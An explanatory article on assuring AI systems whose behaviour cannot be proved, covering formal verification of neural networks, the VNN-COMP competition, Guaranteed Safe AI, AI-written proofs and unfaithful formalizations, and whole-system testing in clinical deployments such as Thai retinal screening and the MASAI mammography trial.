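# Testing AI systems whose behaviour cannot be proved, and why their conditions of use must be stated

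## Proof, testing and the argument for stated conditions

In engineering, assurance is justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably, together with the evidence for that confidence. For software, the evidence comes mainly from mathematical proofs that a program does what it should and from tests, in which engineers run the program and check its output. A proof covers every input in the set it deals with, while tests cover only the inputs somebody tried.

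Most current AI systems learn their behaviour from data, and there is no proof for most of the properties people care about in them. Confidence in these systems rests mainly on running them and recording what they do. Some engineers and testing bodies hold that a claim such as "this system is 98% accurate" is incomplete until its author states who will use the system, where, and for what purpose. This conclusion affects how companies document AI products, but the argument for it has several steps, some of them open to dispute.

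### A program with a specification

A sorting routine takes a list and returns it in order. Its *specification*, the precise statement of what it must and must not do, fits in a sentence: no item in the output is smaller than the one before it, and the output holds exactly the items that were in the input. (Without the second condition, a program that always returned an empty list would pass.)

*Verification* means checking a program against its specification. Formal verification, the strictest kind, is a mathematical proof that the program, or a model of it, satisfies the specification for every input in a stated set. Attempting such a proof can reveal a flaw that testing before release missed, as happened with TimSort, the default sorting routine in Java, Python and Android. TimSort finds stretches of the list that are already in order and merges them. Its design relies on a rule that each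 stretch still waiting to be merged must be longer than the next two put together. The Java version did sort lists, but researchers trying to prove it correct found that the rule could fail, as *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort* (2018) recounts. The flaw could crash the program, according to *Verifying OpenJDK's LinkedList using KeY* (2019). *A Verified Timsort C Implementation in Isabelle/HOL* (2018) later gave a proof for a version written in C, using software that checks each step of the mathematics.

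*Validation* concerns whether a program suits its intended use. A sorting routine that has been proved correct can still fail validation. If it orders names by their computer character codes, "Zola" comes before "de Beauvoir", because capital letters have lower codes than small ones. The output meets the specification but is unsuitable for a library catalogue. NIST's *Outline* (2025), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology drew up for a planned standard on AI testing, notes that validation requires knowledge of the use case, the context and the organisation's requirements. An engineer can verify a sorting routine without this knowledge. *Experimental validation* means running the system under chosen conditions and judging from the results whether it is fit for its intended use.

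In *black-box testing*, the tester supplies inputs and examines the outputs without looking at the code. The tester needs a way to decide whether each output is right, which engineers call a test oracle. A few lines of code can check whether a list has been sorted correctly, so a tester can try millions of lists overnight.

The definitions of testing, evaluation, verification and validation for AI are not fully settled. NIST was still asking the public how to define them when it published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* in August 2026.

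### A program without one

To build a program that examines photographs from a car's camera and reports whether a pedestrian is in view, developers collect photographs, have people label them, and run a training procedure. The procedure adjusts the numbers, often millions of them, inside a neural network until the network's answers mostly match the labels. No one ever writes a rule for what a pedestrian looks like.

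Khlaaf and Ryan write in *Verification of the learned model*, part of the University of York's guidance on assuring autonomous systems, that the design of such systems determines "how they learn, but not what they will learn". Traditional formal methods assume that design and implementation fix what a program does, and that an analyst can work out its behaviour from the source code. Neither assumption holds for the pedestrian detector. Its source code mostly multiplies and adds, and the same code with different numbers might pick out road signs. *Verification of neural networks*, from the French research institute CEA-List, describes these networks as very large calculations with no obvious link to the result.

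Khlaaf and Ryan tried the older tools on YOLO, a program that recognises objects in images. A commercial analyser, which examines code without running it, found memory leaks, possible divisions by zero in the training code, and memory handling that could load incorrect but plausible numbers into the network. These faults are worth fixing, but even with them fixed, we would not know whether YOLO will detect a cyclist at dusk.

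The specification is also missing, because nobody can state in terms of pixel values what makes a photograph contain a pedestrian. This is to be expected, since engineers turn to machine learning partly because they cannot program the function by hand, as Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) observe in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*. Without a specification, it is also hard to provide a test oracle, the means of determining the correct result for each test. Somebody has to look at each photograph and decide, and people disagree about blurred figures and reflections in shop windows. A technical report on testing AI from the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2020) treats this difficulty of knowing the expected result as the main challenge in the field.

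### Two attitudes to software assurance

Long before neural networks reached cars, assessors of critical software disagreed about what evidence to require. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) describes two extreme positions. In the *statistical* approach, assessors run the software in an environment that reproduces its real use, record any failures, and estimate the failure rate, meaning the probability that the software fails on any one execution. They can accept a faulty program if it fails rarely enough. In the *perfectionist* approach, assessors look for reasons to believe that the program has no faults, such as good development practice, inspections, systematic testing and proofs.

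Bertolino and Strigini put both positions into one calculation. Let *p* be the probability that the program has no faults, and let θ be its failure rate if it does have some. If executions are independent, the probability that it gets through *T* of them without failing is

*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − θ)ᵀ

As *T* grows, the second part shrinks towards zero and *p* stays the same. This hardly matters for a nuclear plant's protection system, which might face 60 demands in 30 years, because a failure rate of one in a thousand still gives a 94% chance of no failures. An airliner type might make 3.6 million flights over its life, and even a failure rate of one in ten million per flight leaves only about a 70% chance that no aircraft of the type ever has the failure. For a critical system in a million cars, making three billion trips in total, a rate of one in a billion per trip leaves a 5% chance of no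 failures. An assessor with good grounds for 90% confidence that the software has no such fault could claim at least a 90% chance of no failures in all three cases, however long the system is in service.

Good grounds for such confidence are hard to find, though. Bertolino and Strigini think it plausible for very simple programs, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, or where a proof rules out one specific kind of failure. They also point out that a proof concerns the program text, which is an abstract object, and cannot guarantee how a physical computer will serve its actual users. And 99% confidence that a program is perfect puts no limit on how bad the program might be if it is not. The guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket went into service with a defect that was certain to destroy the mission, and one realistic test would have exposed it. The statistical approach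 has a different weakness, because its estimate is only as good as the match between the test inputs and the inputs in real use, and that match is difficult to judge.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that failures in neural networks are so easy to find that a perfect model for a real-world task is unlikely to exist. If so, the probability *p* that a learned component is perfect is at or near zero. Its assessment must then rely on the failure rate, so it matters whether the test conditions resembled the conditions of use.

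### The argument

The case for stating conditions of use can now be set out in five steps:

1. Assurance comes from proof about a system's internals or from its observed behaviour.
2. For AI systems, the proofs that matter are missing.
3. So assurance must come from observing the whole system.
4. Observations support claims only about conditions like those observed.
5. So every claim about an AI system must state its conditions.

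Standards bodies lend some support to the claim that the proofs are missing. NIST writes in its outline that formal verification of large models is "not generally achievable", and adds that some characteristics of systems built on large language models are probably impossible to establish with complete certainty. A draft ISO/IEC specification on verification and validation (2025) is more guarded. The draft, which went back to its committee in October 2025, states that engineers can verify "some" AI systems against their specifications, and it presents formal methods as a complement to testing. The qualification "that matter" is necessary because researchers have proved certain narrower properties of neural networks.

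An error rate depends on the conditions of use. Bensalem and colleagues define it as the sum of the probabilities of meeting, in use, each input on which the network is wrong. Engineers call the probabilities of meeting the various inputs the operational profile. Suppose the pedestrian detector errs on 1% of daytime photographs and 20% of night-time ones. Its error rate is just under 2% for a driver who does 5% of their driving at night, and 10.5% for a taxi that works half its hours in the dark. Because the same network produces both figures, neither means much without the operational profile used to calculate it.

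Assurance engineers have long written conditions into their definitions. An assurance case is the documented argument that a system is fit for service. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, repeats a definition that requires the case to show that the system is "adequately dependable for a given application in a given environment". *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written around the US Defense Department's needs, defines assurance as grounds for confidence in a system "while operating within its defined scope". *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) requires a case for an autonomous system to cover the environment in which it will operate. The car industry calls a stated set of such conditions the operational design domain.

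A system proved correct would still need stated conditions of use. Bloomfield remarks that even when engineers have proved software correct, people must still ask whether the models behind the proof apply to the situation at hand. A proof holds for a stated set of inputs and under stated assumptions, and its author has to write these down to get a proof. A tester, however, can run a thousand photographs through a network and report a percentage without saying where the photographs came from.

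### Who reasons this way

The Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE), France's national body for measurement and testing, has evaluated AI systems since 2008. It now counts more than 1,500 evaluations, in fields including medicine, defence and autonomous vehicles. Guillaume Avrin, then head of its AI evaluation department and later France's national coordinator for AI, explained LNE's reasoning in a 2021 interview with the French AI magazine ActuIA. Avrin defines a black box as a system whose inner workings are inaccessible, whether physically, logically or because no human can understand them. He says such a system's behaviour is "not formally demonstrable", so "Only the experimental way remains". He compares this with the hardness of a material, which a laboratory measures when it cannot calculate it from the chemical composition.

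Avrin's definition covers two different obstacles. The first is that a client may refuse to show a laboratory its code, which a contract can fix. The second is that the network's millions of numbers remain unintelligible even when the client hands them over. The five-step argument depends on the second obstacle.

Avrin also gives a practical reason for identifying the conditions of use, which is that testers have to create them. To judge whether test data are complete, evaluators list the use cases, conditions of use, contraindications and factors that could affect performance, such as weather, light and temperature, and then check how well the data cover them. They test the whole system by giving it inputs and comparing its behaviour with reference answers. They must also keep their test data separate from the developer's training data. For a rare disease, where the developer may hold almost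 the only data in the world, Avrin suggests using records that the developer kept out of training and adding noise and other disturbances to them.

No laboratory can test every situation, and LNE trades completeness against realism. Its simulator can run several million variations of a robot's surroundings, but it tests only the algorithm. A second facility places the actual robot inside a 300-degree projected scene, and a third tests it physically, with rough terrain, door handles and a climatic chamber. Avrin notes that a person can pass a driving test in thirty minutes, while an autonomous vehicle must cover several thousand kilometres before approval. He therefore sees the main difficulty as deciding how large and varied the test environment has to be, more than the system being a black box.

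LNE sells evaluations, so it has an obvious interest in the view that only testing is adequate. The same is true of TÜV Austria, a certification company, which reached a similar position with partners in Linz and Hagenberg in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023). They ask developers to define the distribution of inputs in the application domain, set minimum performance according to risk, and test the final model on independent random samples. But the innovation laboratory of CNIL, France's data protection regulator, does not sell evaluations, and it also recommends studying a model's behaviour without examining its internal workings. In CNIL's *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters*, the developer's role is to supply the context of design, the known limitations and the tasks on which the model performs worse.

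### Which steps are in dispute

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, deny that proof about the AI and observation of it are the only options (step 1), and so reject the conclusion that assurance must come from observing the whole (step 3). Engineers can surround an AI component with simpler conventional parts that guard against its mistakes, and draw much of their confidence from those parts. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, criticise the field's drift from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI".

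The absence of useful proofs (step 2) is also in question. Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, a companion to Khlaaf and Ryan's guidance of the same title, hold that formal methods can give sound assurances for neural networks. Few people deny that observations support claims only about similar conditions (step 4), but the step doesn't specify how similar the conditions must be, and a dispute about a particular product will usually be about that. The demand that every claim state its conditions (step 5) is hard to meet for general-purpose models, such as large language models, because people put them to uses that the developer never listed and could not have tested one by one.

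## What can be proved about a neural network

Researchers do prove things about neural networks, although step 2 of the argument is that the proofs that matter are missing for AI systems. A trained network is a fixed calculation built from additions, multiplications and a few simple functions, so in principle mathematicians can reason about it like any other formula. How much they can prove depends on the size of the network and on whether anyone can state the requirement mathematically.

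### A small proof by hand

A *verification query* consists of a network, a set of inputs, and a condition that the network's output must meet for every input in the set. The program that runs the query, called a verifier, may prove that the condition holds, find a counterexample (an input in the set for which the condition fails), or run out of time.

Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Here is a network with two inputs and two ReLU units:

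*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

Let both inputs lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and let the condition be that *y* is always greater than −0.5.

The proof method that takes the least computation is to work out the range of each part separately. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU leaves it unchanged. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the second unit's output lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the second unit's range from the first's puts *y* between −1 and 2. This attempt fails because that range includes values below −0.5.

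The condition is still true. For *y* to reach −1, the sum would have to be 0 and the difference would have to be 1. The first requires both inputs to be 0, and the second requires *x*₁ to be 1, so no input can satisfy both. The calculation went wrong because it handled the two units separately, although they share their inputs.

A better method is to split the problem according to whether the second unit is active:

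- If *x*₁ is at least as large as *x*₂, the second unit gives *x*₁ − *x*₂. Then *y* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₂, which lies between 0 and 2.
- If *x*₁ is smaller than *x*₂, the second unit gives 0. Then *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, which also lies between 0 and 2.

So *y* never falls below 0, and the condition holds for every input. The proof depends on the algebra as well as the split, because *x*₁ has to cancel out. Using separate ranges in the first case would have given −1 to 2 again.

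The first unit did not need to be split into cases, since *x*₁ + *x*₂ is never negative. Each unit whose input could have either sign doubles the number of cases, so *n* such units can produce 2ⁿ cases. Ten units give 1,024 cases. Three hundred give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Verifiers avoid most of these cases by finding better bounds before they split. For example, when *z* lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is never more than (*z* + 1)/2. Replacing the second unit with this line shows that *y* is at least 0.5*x*₁ + 1.5*x*₂ − 0.5, and so at least −0.5. This bound is much better than −1, but it does not quite prove our condition that *y* is greater than −0.5, so a verifier would now have to split. If the condition were that *y* is greater than −0.6, the verifier could stop without splitting. Computer scientists call this alternation of bounding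 and splitting *branch and bound*.

### The verification competition

Since 2020, researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules. Teams submit their verifiers, and the organisers run them on cloud computers of equal cost, generally allowing up to six hours for each set of queries. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for running out of time, and it loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

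The organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a working counterexample. Some sets of queries exist only to catch faulty verifiers. In one of them, every query has a hidden counterexample, so any tool that reports a proof probably has a bug.

Eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew. The winner was α,β-CROWN, from a team based at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. It combines straight-line bounds like the one above with splitting, and runs on graphics processors. The table lists five of the query sets, as Kaulen and colleagues describe them.

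| Queries | Task of the network | Parameters | Inputs | What the verifier must prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Advising aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 5 | Ten written rules |
| safeNLP | Sorting sentences into two classes | 4,000 | 30 | Reworded sentences stay in the same class |
| ViT | Classifying small photographs | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The class stays the same after tiny changes to the pixels |
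| cGAN | Generating pictures of a vehicle at a requested distance | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | The distance estimated from the picture is close to the one requested |
| VGGNet16 | Classifying photographs | 138 million | about 150,000 | The class stays the same after small changes to the pixels of given photographs |

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of whether a verifier can handle a network. VGGNet16 is more than ten thousand times the size of an ACAS Xu network, but its queries cover only small changes to particular photographs, sometimes to a single pixel. In such a small region, many units never change sign, so the verifier doesn't have to split them into separate cases. Each ACAS Xu network has only 300 units, but the rules cover broad ranges of flight situations. The original proof attempts took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished.

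The vision transformers in the ViT queries are the networks most similar to today's large language models, which are also transformers but have billions of parameters. The α,β-CROWN team proposed these queries and cut the networks down to two or three layers to make them manageable. These small transformers classify only about 60% of their test photographs correctly.

A verifier that is fast on every neural network is unlikely to exist. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester created another set of queries by converting 3-SAT problems, a hard type of logic puzzle, into small neural networks. Answering the query about one of these networks also shows whether the original puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle, and most computer scientists believe no program can be.

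The competition took place again in July 2026, with 13 tools and 3,618 queries. α,β-CROWN won again, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A new tool, vibecheck, came second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, write it in two months. But the networks had hardly grown since the year before. VGGNet16 was still the largest listed, and the vision transformers were the same size. A deliberately simple tool, which searches for a counterexample and then tries bounds without splitting, came ninth of the 13.

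Ladner and colleagues also had to account for rounding. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers when they run a network. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that were off by a tiny margin, so one tool could prove a condition while another "disproved" it, and both could in principle count as right. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that works only within a margin of 0.0001 on the output still earns points, but it no longer counts against a tool that has proved the condition. The organisers acknowledge that this is a compromise and that the answer in borderline cases can depend on the software used to run the network.

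### Writing the requirement down

A verifier that could answer any query about any network in a second would complete the work of verifying ACAS Xu, because the network's five inputs describe the positions and movements of two aircraft and its rules are about those same quantities. For example, the network must not report that there is no conflict when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. An engineer can turn "straight ahead" and "approaching" into ranges of angles and speeds. Grese and Pasareanu's view that formal methods can give sound assurances for neural networks is reasonable for networks of this kind.

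The instant verifier would be of little use for the pedestrian detector because there is no specification to check the detector against. This is also true of a language model that must never give "a harmful answer". The same statement of a medicine's lethal dose is useful to a nurse and dangerous to somebody in crisis, so no formula about the text alone could separate the two cases. Faster computers and better algorithms will help with the problem of scale, but not with the lack of a specification.

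Without such a formula, researchers usually try to prove a property called *local robustness*, which means that the network's answer for a photograph labelled by a person stays the same under any slight change to its pixels. In the ViT queries, each pixel may change by up to 1/255 of the brightness range, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. This condition is precise, and proving it rules out a real type of failure, in which an attacker alters an image invisibly to change the network's answer.

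However, the proof covers only images that are almost identical to one photograph. It would not apply to a picture of the same pedestrian taken a second later, because most pixels would differ by more than the proof allows. The meaning of "pedestrian" still comes from the person who labelled the photograph. A robust network can also be inaccurate. Even if somebody proved that the small transformers were robust around every photograph they classify correctly, they would still misclassify about 40% of the test set.

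Engineers can also set partial requirements. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. No formula gives the correct lifetime, but engineers can require the estimate to move in the right direction as the sensor readings change, or to stay within a given range for certain readings. The version of the competition's specification language introduced in 2026 can also express conditions that compare two runs of a network, or two different networks. Partial requirements can expose a bad network, but a network that meets them all may still give poor estimates.

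The safeNLP queries come closest to the problem of harmful answers. They use one collection of sentences in which people ask a chatbot whether it is human and another of medical questions. The researchers varied each sentence by adding typing errors, changing words and paraphrasing, and used a language model to convert every variation into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box that contained all the variations of a sentence. The verifier has to prove that a small network puts every point in the box into the right class.

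This gives an approximate formula for "means the same as this sentence". A paraphrase that nobody generated could fall outside the box, and the box may contain points for sentences with a different meaning. The proof covers a classifier with about 4,000 parameters, but not the language model that produces the numbers. The classifier's designers suggest it could filter what reaches a larger, unverified system.

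### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed writing requirements about an AI system's effects, which are often easier to describe than its correct outputs. In their approach, a *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is accurate. The guarantee can also be a limit on the probability of harm.

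For an insulin pump controlled by a neural network, the world model might be a set of equations for how blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise, with ranges for whatever varies between patients. The specification could be that blood sugar must stay above a dangerously low level. It would not need to give the correct dose for each moment. The verifier would have to show that the controller's doses meet the specification in every situation the equations allow.

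The approach is harder to apply to the pedestrian detector. A specification can forbid collisions without defining a pedestrian in pixels. But the network receives camera images, so the world model must describe the images a camera produces when people are on the road, which is much the same problem as defining a pedestrian in pixels.

Researchers have tried a small version of this with a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera, which Kaulen and colleagues include among their queries. A second network generates runway images from four numbers. Two give the aircraft's position and heading relative to the centre line, and two represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier examines both networks joined together, so it handles four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. Any proof covers the images the generator can produce. Whether it also covers images from a real camera on a wet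 evening depends on how good the generator is, which the proof does not establish.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete sets of rules that a verifier could use. Even with such rules, engineers could rarely collect enough accurate data about the starting conditions. One of his examples is a machine that synthesises DNA. Proving that it will never make anything harmful would require a model of what an arbitrary DNA sequence does inside a human body. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a researcher at Anthropic, made a related argument in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He sees a use for formal methods, but doubts that they can be the main way to make AI safe in a world that we can model only in part.

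Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the original proposal, replied to both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She accepts that every guarantee is relative to a world model, but thinks a guarantee can still be worth having because a model can include its own uncertainty and developers can start with limited applications instead of modelling the whole world. She also expects AI to reduce the effort that modelling takes.

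This reply seems right about insulin pumps and power grids, where engineers already trust their equations enough to design equipment with them. It gives much less support to proving a general assistant safe, because such an assistant affects the world mainly through what people do after reading its answers, and no comparable equations describe what people do. The two sides mostly agree about what a proof can establish, but they disagree about how much of what people want from AI lies in areas with good models and how quickly those areas will grow.

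### Proofs written by AI

Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI expected AI systems to do much of the mathematical work, and by 2026 these systems were doing it. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), its model Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. The proof contains 13 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check.

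A small program called a proof checker checks every step and rejects any that is invalid, so nobody has to read all 13 million lines to trust the result. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, therefore considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models. Their tendency to make things up does little harm here, because the checker rejects a bad proof and the model has to try again. In December 2025, he predicted that AI would bring formal verification of software into the mainstream.

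In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem showed how far formal verification of ordinary code had come. Verifying software has historically taken experts years, which made it impractical for most projects, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Their work began with *fuzz tests*, which feed a program huge numbers of partly random inputs to see whether it crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on widely used open-source libraries.

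Anthropic restated the expected results of these tests as mathematical properties, and Claude wrote the proofs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs for 123 libraries and took a few weeks. Each proof establishes that the program will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. A fuzz test could try only a tiny fraction of those inputs. Claude also found and patched bugs, but it failed to produce a proof for some programs.

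The guarantee applies only to programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor, and running as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory on a mathematical model of Linux. The libraries may still have bugs that these tests don't reach. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. A week after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented what Zellic and V12 believe is the first published machine-checked proof about everything a Linux process does while running such an x86 program. They, too, combined AI models with human experts.

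These projects make proof practical for a great deal of software that previously relied on testing alone. This scale was possible partly because the requirement was easy to state. "Does not crash" means the same for a program that reads images as for one that compresses files, so nobody had to work out what each library was for. Proving that a program does its particular job correctly requires a specification of that job. The operating system kernel seL4 has such a proof, but experts took years to specify and verify its roughly 8,700 lines of C.

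The program that runs a neural network is also ordinary code. The new methods might well prove that it is free of the memory faults that Khlaaf and Ryan found in YOLO, and they should make it easier to verify any guard that engineers place around a model. But a network that misses every cyclist can still run without crashing, and neither Claude nor a human mathematician has a formula for "cyclist" that a proof could use.

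### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Language models readily translate informal statements into formal mathematics, which is called *formalization*, so they might be able to write the missing specifications as well as the proofs. But a checker can only confirm that a proof is valid, not that the statement proved is the one somebody intended.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a paper on a test called FaithformBench. Researchers gave a formalization model the deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct answer is 45, since 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. The model translated the statement into Lean, but specified that *x* must be a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. In logic, anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable, and a checker would accept the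 proof.

FaithformBench found silent changes of this kind in every specially trained formalization model it tested. The problem was worst in the models that were best at translating correct statements, so a good record on ordinary examples gives little protection against it. Tolmach and Klaus also cite an AI agent whose translations of graduate-level mathematics passed Lean's checks 89.5% of the time but were faithful to the original only 60.5% of the time.

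Similar errors occur when models describe existing software. Researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how the database Etcd keeps its copies in agreement. It returned essentially the textbook version of the method, which passed every check but bore little resemblance to Etcd's actual code. Across the leading models, such descriptions scored close to 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real program. Using a second language model as a reviewer helps only partly, since reviewing models missed a quarter of the faults in another experiment with AI-written specifications.

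Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which does formal verification for clients, so they have a commercial reason to stress the value of expert help. But they don't dismiss the AI-written proofs, and they describe how an Anthropic engineer had Claude formalize one of the company's own programs and obtained 16 sets of fixes for real bugs. An unfaithful formalization can still help find bugs, because a programmer can confirm each one in the program itself, but it is far riskier to rely on it to claim that no bugs remain.

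Part of the translation is easier for a neural network because the network is already a formula, apart from rounding. A verifier can work on it directly, without anyone describing its code in another language. The risk lies in formalizing the requirement and the world model. An AI system asked to formalize "the car does not endanger pedestrians" would produce some formula and might then produce a valid proof of it, even if the formula misstated the requirement. We can spot the error in the arithmetic example because we know that the answer should be 45. We have no agreed answer to check a formula for "endanger" against, so somebody who understands roads would have to examine every definition and assumption.

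For ordinary programs, Tolmach and Klaus recommend a translator that follows fixed rules, ideally one that has been proved correct. An easier check is to run the formal description and the original program on the same inputs and compare the results. This can't prove that the two are equivalent, but it catches some mistakes. The corresponding check for a world model is to compare its predictions with measurements from real roads or real patients, so confidence in the proof depends partly on experiments.

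## Why the whole system is tested, and what else counts as evidence

The third step of the argument is that, without the proofs that matter, assurance must come from observing the whole system. A neural network is only one part of that system. A camera or keyboard supplies its inputs, ordinary software passes its outputs along, and people decide how to act on them. Developers often test the network alone because they can run it on a stored collection of labelled examples in an afternoon. A good score on such a test is useful, but it can be a poor guide to what happens once nurses, radiologists or customers are involved.

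### An accurate model in eleven clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes if nobody catches it early. In 2020 Thailand had about 4.5 million patients to screen and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and a result could take ten weeks. A Google deep-learning system recognised signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle give a result within ten minutes, MIT Technology Review reported in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020).

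Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied how the system worked in 11 Thai clinics, watching nurses screen patients and interviewing them over eight months. Google had trained the network on high-quality scans and designed it to reject photographs below a certain standard. In the clinics, nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* gives a range of 8% to 39% for a Thai study at several sites. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Slow internet connections also delayed uploads, and one nurse complained of screening only ten patients in the first two hours.

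An invented example shows how far the network's accuracy can differ from the clinic's. Suppose 1,000 people come for screening, 100 of them have the disease, and the network detects 90% of cases when it accepts the photograph. With perfect photographs, it would find 90 of the 100. If it rejects a fifth of the photographs, from sick and healthy people alike, it finds 72 of the 80 sick people whose images it accepts, and the other 20 have to travel to a specialist. If they all go and the specialist misses nobody, the total is 92, slightly more than with perfect photographs. If only half of them go, it is 82. In both cases, 180 healthy people are referred unnecessarily. The network is equally accurate on the photographs it accepts throughout, but the number of cases found depends on whether people can afford the bus fare and a day off work.

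The researchers partly solved the problem by changing the procedure. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020), Google's account of the study, eye specialists began to review rejected images alongside the patient's medical records, and patients no longer got an automatic referral. A test of the network on stored images would not have shown this improvement.

Later results were more encouraging. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* covers 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme and reports 94.7% accuracy in detecting sight-threatening disease. Specialists also checked every image as a safety measure. Google's system has since screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, according to *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025).

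### Testing radiologists and AI together

Interviews and observation can uncover problems like these, but they can't measure how much a system improves care. Researchers can measure that with a randomised trial of the system together with the people who use it. The MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

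In the AI group, the software gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. The radiologists could also use the software to help them find cancers.

The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which screening has not detected and which are found before the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance that they needed to rule out a rate more than 20% higher with AI, and the interval's upper limit, 18% higher, is just within that margin. The trial therefore gives good evidence that AI-supported screening is not much worse on this measure, but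 it does not show whether it is better.

AI-supported screening found a larger share of the cancers, 80.5% against 73.8%, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) cites an earlier analysis of the trial showing that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Sánchez also notes that the trial took place in one national programme with one AI product, and did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

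These results come from a particular arrangement of software and radiologists, in which the software was version 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, and the older one to 87.1%. A hospital that installed version 2.1 under the same rules would send a somewhat different set of mammograms to a second radiologist. The change might well be an improvement, but the trial did not test it.

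Nobody could have worked out the MASAI result from the software's accuracy alone, because people do not work with AI in a predictable way. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to GPT-4 and 74% for doctors without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the doctors gained so little, but they may have rejected good suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

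People can also trust an AI system too much. In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers rated 46% of mammograms correctly, down from 82%, and inexperienced readers rated 20% correctly, down from 80%. The suggestions were fake, and they were wrong far more often than a real product's, so we can't infer from these figures how often radiologists in hospitals trust AI too much.

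Screening readers may also be more likely to miss a cancer when the AI software they are using fails to flag it. In one study, ten British readers examined cancers that an AI system had failed to flag. Their median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. Multiplying the software's miss rate by the readers' usual miss rate would therefore underestimate how many cancers both miss. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it gives a reason to test the reader and the software together.

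### Checking an agent's actions one at a time

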